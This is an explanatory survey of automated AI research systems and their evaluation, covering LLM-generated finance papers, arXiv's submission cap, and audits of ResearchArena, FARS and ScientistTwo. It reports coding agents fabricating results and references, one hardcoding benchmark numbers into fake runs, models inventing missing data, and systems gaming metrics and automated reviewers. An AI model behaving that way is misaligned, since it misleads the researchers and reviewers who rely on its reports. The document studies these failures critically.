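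Many of the 96 signals are also variants of one another rather than separate discoveries. Of the 95 in the list of generated papers, 37 divide the change in a company's common stock by some other item, such as sales or total assets, and 22 do the same with the change in long-term debt issuance. The last test compares each signal with predictors already in the literature but not with the other surviving signals, so a single underlying pattern could pass it dozens of times.

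The testing was still the demanding part of the pipeline. It eliminated more than 99% of the 17,074 candidates, and the final test compared candidates with over 200 known predictors that other researchers had spent years finding. A signal that passed every test is much less likely to be a chance result or a rediscovery of a known predictor than one that passed only the first. But the 96 signals that passed were not hard to find, because the mining and testing took only about a day of computing, and anyone with the database and the code could have found them.

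### Three theories for every signal

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave each signal a name and an acronym. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then received each signal's statistical report and wrote three versions of a paper about the signal, each with a different economic explanation. This final stage produced 288 papers in minutes.

The prompt for the introduction required four parts, including three paragraphs of "hypothesis development" that had to present "economic mechanisms linking the signal to returns" and support each claim with citations. It also included the line "Highlight methodological innovations", although every paper used the same method. Some of the signals' names have little to do with how the signals are calculated. For example, "Inventory Efficiency Ratio" is the change in common stock divided by the cost of goods sold. It contains no inventory figure, and the naming prompt had ruled out the word "ratio".

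Psychologists use the term HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) for presenting a theory as if it came before the result. Novy-Marx and Velikov list the papers under the author name I. M. Harking.

Fitting a theory to a known result is easy because economic theory can explain either outcome. Suppose that companies with a high value of some signal go on to earn higher returns. A writer can propose that these companies are riskier, so investors require a higher return, or that investors overlooked good news in the accounts and the share price rose later. If the returns had been lower, the writer could have said that the companies were safer or that investors had been too optimistic about them.

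When a writer picks a theory because it fits the result, the theory will fit whether or not it is true, so the fit is not evidence for it. For example, the three versions of each paper offer different explanations for identical evidence. If the three explanations of a signal exclude one another, at most one is right, so at least 192 of the 288 papers explain their result wrongly, and the data don't show which.

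A theory devised after the observation can still have value. Novy-Marx and Velikov give the example of Newton, who according to legend saw the apple fall first and thought of gravitation afterwards. His theory was convincing because it also explained the tides and the motion of the planets. They recommend judging economic explanations partly by the new predictions they make, beyond the original finding. An automated researcher could derive a further prediction from each of the three theories and test it on data it had not yet used. Such tests could distinguish between the theories, but the pipeline does not include them.

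It is unclear how convincing the papers are. Novy-Marx and Velikov describe the introductions as remarkably similar to those of real academic papers, but they had not finished checking whether the stated hypotheses matched the results. Some references were to papers that do not exist. Novy-Marx and Velikov posted the generated papers online and do not report any journal's decision on them.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

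*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) considers what happens as reviewing becomes automated along with research. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that authors who aim at acceptance and reviewers who rely on superficial signs of quality make each other's habits more rewarding, and that together they can crowd out exploratory research. This goes beyond Goodhart's law, because the measure itself gets worse as people aim at it.

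The argument starts from the claim that producing a convincing manuscript now takes less effort than establishing whether its claims are true. The evidence for this is fairly good. Liu and colleagues cite the outside test of The AI Scientist, which found invented numbers, and a benchmark called SciIntegrity-Bench, in which 34.2% of 231 runs failed or gave flawed output. The benchmark's tasks were designed to make finishing conflict with being honest, so that rate does not carry over to ordinary research.

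The next premise is that automated reviewers reward the appearance of good work. AI reviewers have accepted fabricated papers at high rates. Some evidence suggests that they also undervalue originality. Shin and colleagues found that language models concentrate on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than human experts do. In Machado's study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human assessors were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. The grant study is small, and both studies used models that are now old.

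A larger study by Sharma and colleagues, covering more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, partly supports the premise. Differences in the papers' quality explained why reviews that showed signs of machine writing seemed to favour papers that did too. The ratings in fully machine-generated reviews were bunched together and distinguished less well between good and bad papers. Human reviewers who used a language model for help were less lenient.

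Liu and colleagues then assume that a large number of submissions pushes reviewers towards quick methods, but nobody has shown that a heavier load makes reviewers check less. The workload is large. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. Some reviewers also use language models even when the rules restrict them. In an experiment at ICML 2026, 22.5% of survey respondents under the stricter of two policies reported some use. A reviewer may use a model to tidy up an opinion formed by careful reading, or to avoid reading the paper, and the available figures do not show how common each use is.

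The last link is that quick reviewing makes safe work aimed at acceptance more rewarding than exploration. Nobody has measured this either, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would require tracking research strategies and review outcomes together. Each weakness is supported by separate evidence, but the two connections that turn them into a cycle are assumptions, which Liu and colleagues explore with a mathematical model.

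### The model and its numbers

In the model, authors choose between acceptance-oriented and exploratory research, and reviewers choose between careful assessment and "proxy" assessment, which relies on easily checked signs of merit. Choices with higher payoffs become more common. An acceptance is worth 1 to the author. Producing a paper subtracts 0.1 from the author's payoff if it is acceptance-oriented and 0.2 if it is exploratory. The table shows the author's expected payoff, which is the chance of acceptance minus this amount.

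| | Careful review | Proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented paper | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory paper | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

Let y be the share of reviews done by proxy. For authors, the advantage of acceptance-oriented work is −0.1 + 0.4y, which is positive once y exceeds 0.25, so they start to switch to it while three-quarters of reviews are still careful. Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work. For reviewers, the advantage of proxy assessment is −0.2 + 0.4x, which is positive once x exceeds 0.5.

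These two thresholds create two stable outcomes. In one, everybody explores and reviews carefully. In the other, everybody aims at acceptance and reviews by proxy, and no individual gains by changing alone. The outcome depends on where a community starts and how quickly each side adapts. When both sides adapted at the same speed, 532 of the 1,681 starting points in the simulation led to careful review. These are points on a grid, so the count does not estimate the odds for a real conference.

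Both outcomes have a 65% acceptance rate. If an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, value per submission falls from 0.65 under careful review to 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 under proxy review, a 40% loss with no change in the number of publications. But the 0.6 is an assumption. If it were 1.2, value per submission under proxy review would be 0.78, higher than under careful review, even though everyone in the model would behave the same way. The model shows how a loss could stay hidden if acceptance-oriented papers are worth less, but it provides no evidence that they are worth less.

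A variation on the model deserves more attention because it does not depend on reviewers getting worse. If an acceptance-oriented author can submit two papers in the time an exploratory author needs for one, then even when every review is careful, the first author can expect 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 and the second only 0.45. The good outcome is no longer stable, because an author does better by switching away from exploration. Agents that write papers in hours could raise the ratio far above two to one.

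With these numbers, the model shows that independently funded careful reviews would have to cover more than 75% of submissions to guarantee that a community leaves the bad outcome. Paying reviewers for careful work also succeeds if the payment is high enough. A temporary payment can have a lasting effect, but only if it continues until enough people on both sides have changed. Liu and colleagues note that the cycle breaks if automation makes checking take less effort, which would reverse the effect of workload on reviewers. Their argument therefore depends heavily on whether agents become better at checking papers or only at writing them.

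### Polished prose and the loss of a signal

Reviewers used to be able to judge partly from the writing how careful a project had been. Suppose that 90% of careful projects and 30% of hasty ones ended in well-written papers. Good writing would then triple the odds that a project had been careful. If language models raise both figures to 95%, good writing leaves the odds unchanged. Feng and Liu argue, but have not measured, that thin studies now read as confidently as real contributions and that reviewers have to work harder to tell them apart. They call this "polished mediocrity". They also mention that experienced readers can sometimes recognise machine-written text better than detection software can. This helps only a little, because a reviewer who knows that a machine wrote the text still does not know whether the experiment worked.

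The effort research took also used to filter out dull ideas, because few people would spend six months on one. Feng and Liu worry more about correct papers that exist only because they were easy to produce than about obviously bad papers, which reviewers can reject quickly. They also think employers will expect more papers if everybody publishes more, so researchers may not gain any time to think.

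Such papers can also inflate citation counts. Each of the 288 finance papers cites Novy-Marx at least three times and Velikov at least four. Novy-Marx and Velikov calculate that they would gain at least 288 and 384 citations respectively if Google Scholar indexed just one version for each of the 96 signals. Anyone who uses citations to find out whether reviewers chose well, as Cortes and Lawrence did for NeurIPS, would have to remove such papers first.

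### arXiv's cap on submissions

The pressure is visible at arXiv, the largest preprint server, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Volunteer moderators check submissions but do not review them in depth. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that from October 1, 2026, each person could submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time.

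| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, then doubled again in two. Those from September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit. arXiv calls its cap on submissions a stopgap while it improves its procedures and works out a reasonable rate.

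arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards. Its complaint is about quality. Gault (2026) quotes its description of "thin papers of narrow scope" and reports that it also sees more dense, AI-written papers and more "salami" papers, in which researchers slice one study into several articles. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

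The cap followed several narrower measures. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to have an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work.

Despite the cap, submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the policy, and the total might have been higher without it. But the cap applies only to the person who submits, not to every author, so members of a large collaboration can take turns, as the science blogger telescoper (2026) noticed. Five colleagues could still post ten papers a month between them.

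Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of a monthly limit, which counts even rejected submissions. She argues that the amount of science being done should determine how much enters the record each month, but that the volunteers' time now determines it. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight may have more than two results a month worth sharing. The criticism is fair, since the cap treats ten good papers the same as ten thin ones. But an institution might be expected to set a cap when it can't tell good papers from thin ones without a lot of work. In terms of the model by Liu and colleagues, a cap limits the advantage of producing many papers but doesn't make any of them better.

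### Older incentives and better filters

Most of these problems are older than automated research. Novy-Marx and Velikov say that referees and editors often require an "economic story" from authors who have found an interesting pattern, even when others are better placed to explain it. A language model that fits theories to results has learned a practice that journals encourage. People also had trouble recognising novelty before AI reviewers existed. In a 2016 study, Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals, and the highly novel proposals received lower scores.

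Human researchers have therefore long had reasons to choose publishable work over exploratory work. Language models change the time and risk involved. A person who invents a theory to please a referee spends weeks on it and risks their reputation. Novy-Marx and Velikov think that reputation still protects their profession in the long run, because a long list of weak papers rarely leads to its highest honours. That protection is weaker for authors who only need a certain number of publications to get their next job.

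Cheap research also has benefits. Feng and Liu argue that researchers can try more speculative ideas, including ones that nobody could previously justify funding, and abandon dead ends sooner. An agent can also document a failed idea in minutes. Writing up a failure used to take almost as much work as writing up a success and brought much less reward, so many went unpublished. In the finance experiment, a searchable record of the 16,978 signals that failed the tests would probably be more useful than 288 theories about those that passed, because it would show other researchers how many attempts lay behind each success.

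Whether more papers help depends on how well reviewers filter them. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers, of which 100 are good, and its reviewers accept 80% of the good papers and 10% of the weaker ones. They accept 80 good papers and 90 weaker ones, so 47% of the published papers are good. Now suppose automation raises output to 10,000 papers, of which 200 are good. The same reviewers accept 160 good papers and 980 weaker ones, and the share of good papers falls to 14%. Readers have twice as many good papers but much more trouble finding them. To restore the old share, reviewers would have to accept only about 1.8% of the weaker papers, far less than the share The AI Scientist's automated reviewer accepted.

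Feng and Liu suggest that authors declare which tasks they gave to agents and that reviewers grade the depth of a contribution separately from its presentation. Disclosure would help reviewers decide where to look, though people who submit weak papers have the least reason to be candid. Novy-Marx and Velikov put more weight on shared data and code. The tools that let researchers test thousands of signals with little effort also make it easy for others to repeat a test or try it on different data, and good prose doesn't help a paper that fails such a check.

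## ResearchArena and ScientistTwo: checking papers against their code

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell University checked all 117 papers produced by their ResearchArena scaffold against the papers' code. An automated reviewer read only the manuscripts, while a panel of AI agents could also open the code and logs. The researchers then inspected everything themselves. In September, a team at Google reported that papers from ScientistTwo, a far more expensive system, had passed four audits of their code, results and references.

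### Three agents and a few pages of guidelines

ResearchArena gave 13 topics to three commercial coding agents: Claude Code (running Anthropic's Opus 4.6), Codex (OpenAI's GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (Moonshot AI's K2.5). Each agent wrote three papers per topic, for a total of 39 papers per agent. Five topics, such as compiler optimization, needed only ordinary processors, while the other eight, such as computer vision, needed a graphics processor.

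The agents received short guidelines. The one for planning calls for experiments that could fail, because "if they can't produce a negative result, they're not informative". This applies the statistical sense of a hard finding. The one for writing justifies admitting limitations on the grounds that "Reviewers reward honesty - hiding limitations gets papers rejected". An agent that took this literally would have a reason to be honest only where reviewers might notice an omission.

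The guidelines also forbid invented references and require every number in a paper to match the result files exactly.

### Scores from the manuscript alone

The judge that saw only the manuscripts was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an online service from a machine-learning group at Stanford University. It returns comments and a score from 0 to 10, calibrated to ICLR's scale. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, Codex's 4.93 and Kimi Code's 4.24. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the same reviewer score 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. Weighted to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, the human papers averaged 5.42, so Claude Code's papers appeared level with the average human submission.

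The reliability of that comparison depends on how well the reviewer can tell papers apart, which can be measured using the same 200 papers.

| ICLR 2025 submissions | Stanford reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5.59 | 6.54 |
| Rejected | 5.34 | 5.02 |
| Gap | 0.25 | 1.52 |

The gap in human scores between accepted and rejected papers exists partly because area chairs look at those scores when they decide. Even so, 0.25 points is small compared with the scores' standard deviations, which are 0.59 among accepted papers and 0.75 among rejected ones. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen accepted paper outscores a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

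The reviewer gives no formal verdict, so Zhang and colleagues read each review and labelled its recommendation. By their labels, it recommended 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted and 52% of those ICLR had rejected. At ICLR's acceptance rate, about 41% of the papers it recommends would be ones ICLR had accepted, compared with 32% of papers picked at random. Its balanced accuracy is 62%, slightly below the 66% that The AI Scientist's reviewer reached on the same year's papers.

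The agents also did worse on the reviewer's verdicts than on the average scores. The reviewer recommended 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's, compared with about 60% for a typical mix of human submissions.

### Reviewers who can open the code

For the second judgement, all three agents reviewed every paper, including their own, for a total of 351 reviews. Each reviewer could read the project's files but not change them. Its instructions were to compare every number in the paper's tables with the result files, read the logs for signs of real training runs, check that the code did what the paper described, and look up the references online. A fake citation or a mismatched number was grounds for automatic rejection.

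The table sets these scores beside what the human inspectors later found.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs visible | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper disagrees with its code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or wrong references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
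| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The drop in scores may not be due entirely to the artifacts, because the reviewers changed at the same time. Reviewers on the panel differed widely in severity, with Codex giving an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code 5.69. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, all three agents would have scored higher with their code visible than they did with the Stanford reviewer, which didn't see the code. The drop also doesn't follow the rate of fabrication, since the agents Claude Code and Kimi Code had different rates but lost almost the same amount.

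Comparisons within the panel are safer, because a reviewer's strictness affects all of its scores. The panel scored all three agents higher on the topics that needed only ordinary processors, while the Stanford reviewer preferred Codex's and Kimi Code's papers on the other topics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that work in fields like vision and language processing is easy to present attractively, with familiar comparisons and plenty of figures, but that the experiments break more often. In one extreme case, the Stanford reviewer gave a Kimi Code paper on privacy and model compression 5.30, close to the average for rejected human papers, while the panel's average was zero, the score reserved for trivial, wrong or fabricated work.

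*The More You Automate, the Less You See* provides better evidence for the value of artifacts. It used controlled experiments to test two systems for one kind of failure at a time. The failures were much easier to detect with access to the logs and code than with the finished paper alone. Access does not guarantee detection, though. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit called FabScore, which found that 21.2% of the claims in a set of AI-generated papers were fabricated. AI reviewers missed 86.2% of the fabricated claims.

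In one example from ResearchArena, Claude Code wrote a paper on how compiler steps interact and reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. The panel gave the paper 5.33, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher.

### Invented, thin and unfinished experiments

Two of the study's authors together inspected each paper for three faults, with the files and all the reviews at hand.

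*Fabricated results* is a broad label here, covering numbers that differ from the logs, components that the paper describes but the code lacks, settings that differ from the configuration file, and references with wrong details. Some of these could be honest mistakes, but others clearly were not. For a paper on adapting image models to new conditions, Kimi Code had written the benchmark results into the program beforehand and generated each "run" by sampling around them. Several analyses discussed in that paper had no code at all.

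A paper counted as *underpowered* if its evidence was too limited to answer its question, for example if it used one small dataset, one model size or one random seed. The guidelines may have contributed to the use of single seeds, because they repeatedly call for "a fixed random seed" and suggest using fewer seeds when time is short.

*Plan/execution mismatch* means the agent planned a comparison or test but never ran it. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per paper, and spent the least time, about four hours from start to finish. Claude Code planned 10.6 and took 13 hours.

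Codex did by far the best on the integrity check, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to the modest scope of its papers. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper and often called the result a pilot study. One paper tested a single image model on a single standard dataset. An honest report of such a small experiment easily passes an integrity check but teaches the reader little.

Claude Code's fabrications tended to appear when an experiment had failed or produced weak results. This fits the findings of SciIntegrity-Bench, which tests models when honesty conflicts with finishing a task. According to the summary in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), all seven models tested made up data when the data they needed was missing, and differed only in whether they disclosed it. Removing the pressure to finish the task led to far fewer undisclosed cases, but the models still made up data.

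More hardware did not help Codex, whose average score from the panel went from 4.50 to 4.26 when it repeated the eight heavier topics on eight much faster processors. The inspectors concluded that none of the 117 papers would reach the standard of a top venue. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact rates are already dated. The severity of those rates is also hard to judge, because human researchers' papers and code sometimes disagree too, and nobody checked the code of the 200 human papers in the same way.

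### Why the inspectors left novelty aside

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for judging integrity rather than novelty. Whether a number matches the result file or a reference exists is a matter of fact, but competent people can disagree about whether an idea is new. The big conferences also tell reviewers not to reject a paper for lack of novelty alone.

The first reason is a good one for a study with a handful of inspectors and 117 papers in 13 fields. The second is weaker, because a rule against rejecting papers *only* for lack of novelty still lets reviewers weigh novelty among other things.

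The inspection helps show whether a result would have appeared even if the claim were false. It cannot show whether the result took much effort to get or whether somebody already had it, and these questions are half of what makes a finding hard. One Claude Code paper studied how the steps of a data-cleaning process affect each other. Its work closely resembled ShapleyPipe, an existing method that the paper neither cited nor used as a comparison. The panel was instructed to run at least five separate searches for earlier work, yet this paper also received 5.33.

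The inspectors also found the opposite case, another Claude Code paper that they said had a real insight but weak evidence. It asked when algorithms for discovering cause and effect disagree. It found that violations of the algorithms' assumptions about how the data are distributed can be detected fairly reliably, while detection of structural violations stays close to chance. A score for integrity alone would not record that the insight was real.

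*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 38% of the systems it covered include some check for novelty, but it found no developers who reported independent evidence that their check works.

### FARS: 166 papers and 55 human reviewers

The study in which the most human reviewers examined an agent's files concerns FARS, a system from the company Analemma. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the full run produced 166 papers in 417 hours for about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. The $104,000 quoted in ResearchArena covered only about the first hundred papers. The developers supplied nine topics, all in AI, but allowed the system to stray from them, which it did in 94 of the papers.

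Analemma published everything, including weak papers and negative results, and recruited volunteers to review it. Of the 88 people selected, 55 wrote a total of 282 usable reviews of 140 papers. The reviewers had the code, logs and raw data. The standard was lenient in that it did not penalise short papers and treated a well-tested failure as a full contribution.

The Stanford reviewer gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00, while human reviewers gave them 3.23. On the scale the human reviewers used, 6 is the threshold for acceptance. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or more reviewers, two reached that threshold.

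The automated scores also varied little. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) found that the same service gave 75.7% of the first 103 FARS papers scores between 5 and 6. The human ratings ranged from 0 to 6, with 2 the most common. Because the automated scores are so close together for papers of such mixed quality, they are of little use for finding the good ones.

Reviewers formally flagged an integrity problem in 39 of the 140 papers. They described at least one such problem in the written comments of 44% of reviews, most often a flawed experimental design. Among the qualities they rated separately, they scored presentation highest (2.46 out of 4) and contribution lowest (2.00). The contribution score was the best predictor of the overall rating.

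The reviewers were volunteers recruited by the company, and two of those named also helped develop the system. Reviewers had some help from a language model in three-quarters of the reviews, mostly for polishing and summarising. A company's own review would probably overrate its product rather than underrate it, so the low scores are easier to believe.

### ScientistTwo starts from a published result

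*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) sets a much narrower task. It uses 107 papers accepted at recent conferences, including 64 spotlights (papers a conference singles out for attention) from ICML 2026. For each paper, the system received the problem, the paper's code, the datasets and the measures of success, and had to beat the published method.

ScientistTwo first lists the published method's weaknesses and proposes fixes. It ranks the fixes by novelty, using two papers retrieved by web search. It tries two fixes per round for up to four rounds, first on part of the benchmark and then on all of it, and keeps the best. It then runs ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see which ones produce the gain. Finally, it writes a paper, has the automated reviewer ScholarPeer criticise it, and runs further experiments to answer the criticism.

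It improved on the published result for 86 of the 107 problems. The median gain was 7.7%, but a minority of very large gains raised the average to 25.2%.

| | ResearchArena | FARS | ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A field | Nine topics, which the system could leave | A published method with code, data and metrics |
| Papers | 117 | 166 | 86, from 107 problems |
| Cost | About $9 per paper | About $1,120 per paper | About $3,765 per problem |
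| Mean score from the Stanford reviewer | 4.24 to 5.45, by agent | 5.00 | 5.7 |

The developers measured the cost on 33 of the 107 problems. If the average was the same across all of them, each finished paper cost about $4,700, including the money spent on failures.

### The four audits

The four-part audit comes from Google's earlier system *ScientistOne*, whose developers wanted to catch invented citations, scores that nobody can reproduce, and descriptions that do not match the code.

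- *Score verification* reruns the code and compares the output with the numbers in the paper.
- *Specification compliance* looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, including reward hacking.
- *Reference verification* confirms that each cited work exists.
- *Method–code alignment* compares the method as the paper describes it with the method as programmed.

Nam and colleagues report the results for only 49 of the 86 papers, those that began from ICML spotlights. They also ran the audit on versions of the system without its built-in repairs.

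| | Without repairs | With repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Papers whose scores could be reproduced | 50 of 50 | 49 of 49 |
| Papers that broke the rules | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 |
| References that do not exist | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Papers whose method matched the code | 39 of 50 | 49 of 49 |

Even without the repairs, every paper's scores could be reproduced and only about 1% of the references were invented. The perfect scores on the right should be interpreted with care, because the system checks for the same faults before the audit. It discards solutions that break the rules, looks up its references, and compares its method section with the code. If the two disagree, it rewrites the method section, which is valuable because it makes the paper accurate. But before these rewrites, about a fifth of the papers described a different method from the one the system had tested, and the motivation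 and theory written for the described method may not suit the tested one.

The four checks also do not cover everything that went wrong in ResearchArena. Rerunning the code would not have exposed the Kimi Code paper with prewritten results, because the program would have sampled around the same constants again. A person or an agent would have had to read the code and see that no model was involved. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) argues more generally that an automatic check of where results came from verifies "only that artefacts agree with each other", and warns that consistent fabrication could pass such a check. A small experiment on one dataset could also pass all four checks.

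### Whether beating a published score is a hard finding

Some published scores are easy to beat. AutoSOTA, a system from another group, picks one headline number from a paper and edits the code until that number improves. Nam and colleagues compared the two systems on five ICLR papers. AutoSOTA had reported gains on all five, and the median edit changed fewer than ten lines of code.

In one case, AutoSOTA cut a solver's steps from 50 to 10. The program ran 16.7% faster, but those steps kept its answers within the required limits, and AutoSOTA had not measured whether the answers stayed within them. In another, it changed how examples were shown to the language model judge without changing the method itself. When AutoSOTA repeated that evaluation, the score was below the original. A third gain came from a larger model and a standard training trick. These examples come from a competitor's paper,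 which is a reason for caution, but they are specific enough for others to check.

In the third case, ScientistTwo found much the same improvement but did not count it as a success. Its version beat the published method on five of six measures, but ablations showed that the gain came from generic training tricks rather than the new mechanism it had proposed. The standard matters here because a program can score higher without the proposed idea being the cause.

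The result is somewhat weaker because the system tests up to eight ideas per problem and picks the winner using the same full benchmark results that go into the paper. It also keeps later refinements only if they raise the score. The best of eight worthless variations would on average score about 1.4 standard deviations above their mean. A gain of 25% is unlikely to be this kind of luck, but a gain of 2% might be, and testing on fresh data would show whether it was.

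The findings look less hard when judged by whether others could easily have made them. The 21 failures show that ScientistTwo did not always succeed. But in one case it improved a published method for splitting text into tokens by 10.9%, and when the developers had it start from its own result, it gained another 9.6% and then another 8.2%. Three improvements in a row, each taking two or three days, show that the published method was far from its limit. Conference authors usually stop once they have shown that an idea works, which leaves room for others to improve it.

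People also did a good share of the research before the system started. They found the problem, persuaded reviewers that it mattered, chose the data and built working code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes the same advantage, which the agents in that study did not have. The system's contribution is still useful engineering, and in the best cases it comes with evidence about why the method works. Nam and colleagues describe the next goal as going beyond "local algorithmic refinements".

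### How far to trust the review scores

ScientistTwo's papers also scored well with two automated reviewers. The fairest comparison is with the human papers they started from.

| | Stanford reviewer: mean | Stanford reviewer: accepted | ScholarPeer: mean | ScholarPeer: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers, NeurIPS 2025 | 5.5 | 76% | 6.2 | 66% |
| ScientistTwo, same problems | 5.6 | 76% | 7.3 | 88% |
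| Human spotlights, ICML 2026 | 6.1 | 97% | 6.9 | 80% |
| ScientistTwo, same problems | 5.7 | 69% | 7.6 | 94% |

ScholarPeer's scores should carry little weight, because the system revises each paper until it satisfies ScholarPeer or two rounds have passed. On the ICML problems, these revisions raised ScholarPeer's average score from 5.2 to 7.6, while the average from the Stanford reviewer, which was not used in the revisions, rose only from 5.6 to 5.7. This is a clear example of Goodhart's law. But the Stanford reviewer's acceptance rate rose from 49% to 73% in the first round, then fell to 69% in the second. The first set of extra experiments seems to have made the papers more convincing in general, while the second seems mainly to have raised ScholarPeer's scores.

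On the NeurIPS problems, the Stanford reviewer scored ScientistTwo's papers 0.1 points higher than the human papers, but it separates accepted from rejected papers by only 0.25 points. The comparison also leaves out the problems on which the system failed and wrote no paper. It is therefore fair to say that ScientistTwo's papers are about level with the human ones, but not above them. Even that assumes the reviewer is as reliable on machine-written papers as on human ones. FARS gives a reason to doubt this, because people who could see the files scored its papers almost two points lower.

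Nine human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human work. They rated the two equal overall, with ScientistTwo's papers slightly ahead on the breadth of experiments and slightly behind on the soundness of the method. This is the best evidence in the system's favour, but it is hard to reconcile with the FARS reviews unless ScientistTwo's papers are much better than FARS's. They may well be, since ScientistTwo had a narrower task, three times the budget and newer models. However, its developers ran the evaluation, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no public release of the system that would let outsiders repeat it.

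## Shadow evaluations: grading by researchers who worked on the same question

In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a test whose graders had already spent months on the agent's research question. The reviewers in the cases so far, whether people or language models, first saw the question when they read the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues took the central question of a paper that was not yet public, gave it to an agent, and had the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows a study it cannot see. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the idea came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, and a team at Princeton University refined it.

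Because the findings are unpublished, the agent cannot look them up or remember them from training. The graders know which approaches tend to fail and what a convincing test would need. Conference reviewers, by contrast, have a few hours and often disagree about the decision, as the repeated NeurIPS reviews showed. The setup also resembles how a laboratory might use such agents, with a researcher handing over a project and judging whether the result helps. Its main drawback is that each evaluation takes days of work from willing experts, so the study covers only two papers.

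The study is part of CRUX, a project for testing AI on long, messy tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) introduced the project in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. In an earlier CRUX experiment, a similar agent built and shipped an iPhone app without help.

### The two questions

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from the UK AI Security Institute, is about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. The question is whether researchers can break a persona into traits, measure those traits, and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The agent had to produce a method for shifting behaviour in a chosen direction. It also had to test whether the shifts are independent, whether they can be combined, and whether they affect some behaviour the agent had not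 trained for.

The second question, from a group that includes Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, is about distribution shift in models for tables. These models, such as TabPFN, read a set of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without any further training. A shift in the data can lower their accuracy without anyone noticing. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy has dropped, but not when the data have changed harmlessly, for example because someone rescaled a column. The agent also had to explain how the method relies on the way these models are built, and why it would work less well, or not at all, on an ordinary classifier. This last requirement rules out simply applying an existing detector to a new kind of model.

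The papers' authors wrote the questions and tried not to hint at promising approaches. However, the background to the second question lists four features of the models that a detector could exploit, which gave the agent a starting point.

### Six days and $3,000

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had a Linux machine, access to the open web, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for renting graphics processors. The deadline was initially five days and later became six. The agent's goal was to produce a paper worthy of a top AI conference.

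Agents in pilot runs committed to an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues barred agents from starting to write during the first 48 hours unless a subagent (a second copy of the model with its own task) judged that they had explored enough. They also required AI reviews, including one from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also use the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer, and refine.ink, which are outside services. Each agent was limited to one refine.ink review, worth $60.

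People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the scaffold, to ask the agents to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable, and to extend the deadline by a day. They extended it after both agents had listed what they would do with more time and handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject".

### Two rejections

| | Personas | Models for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
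| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

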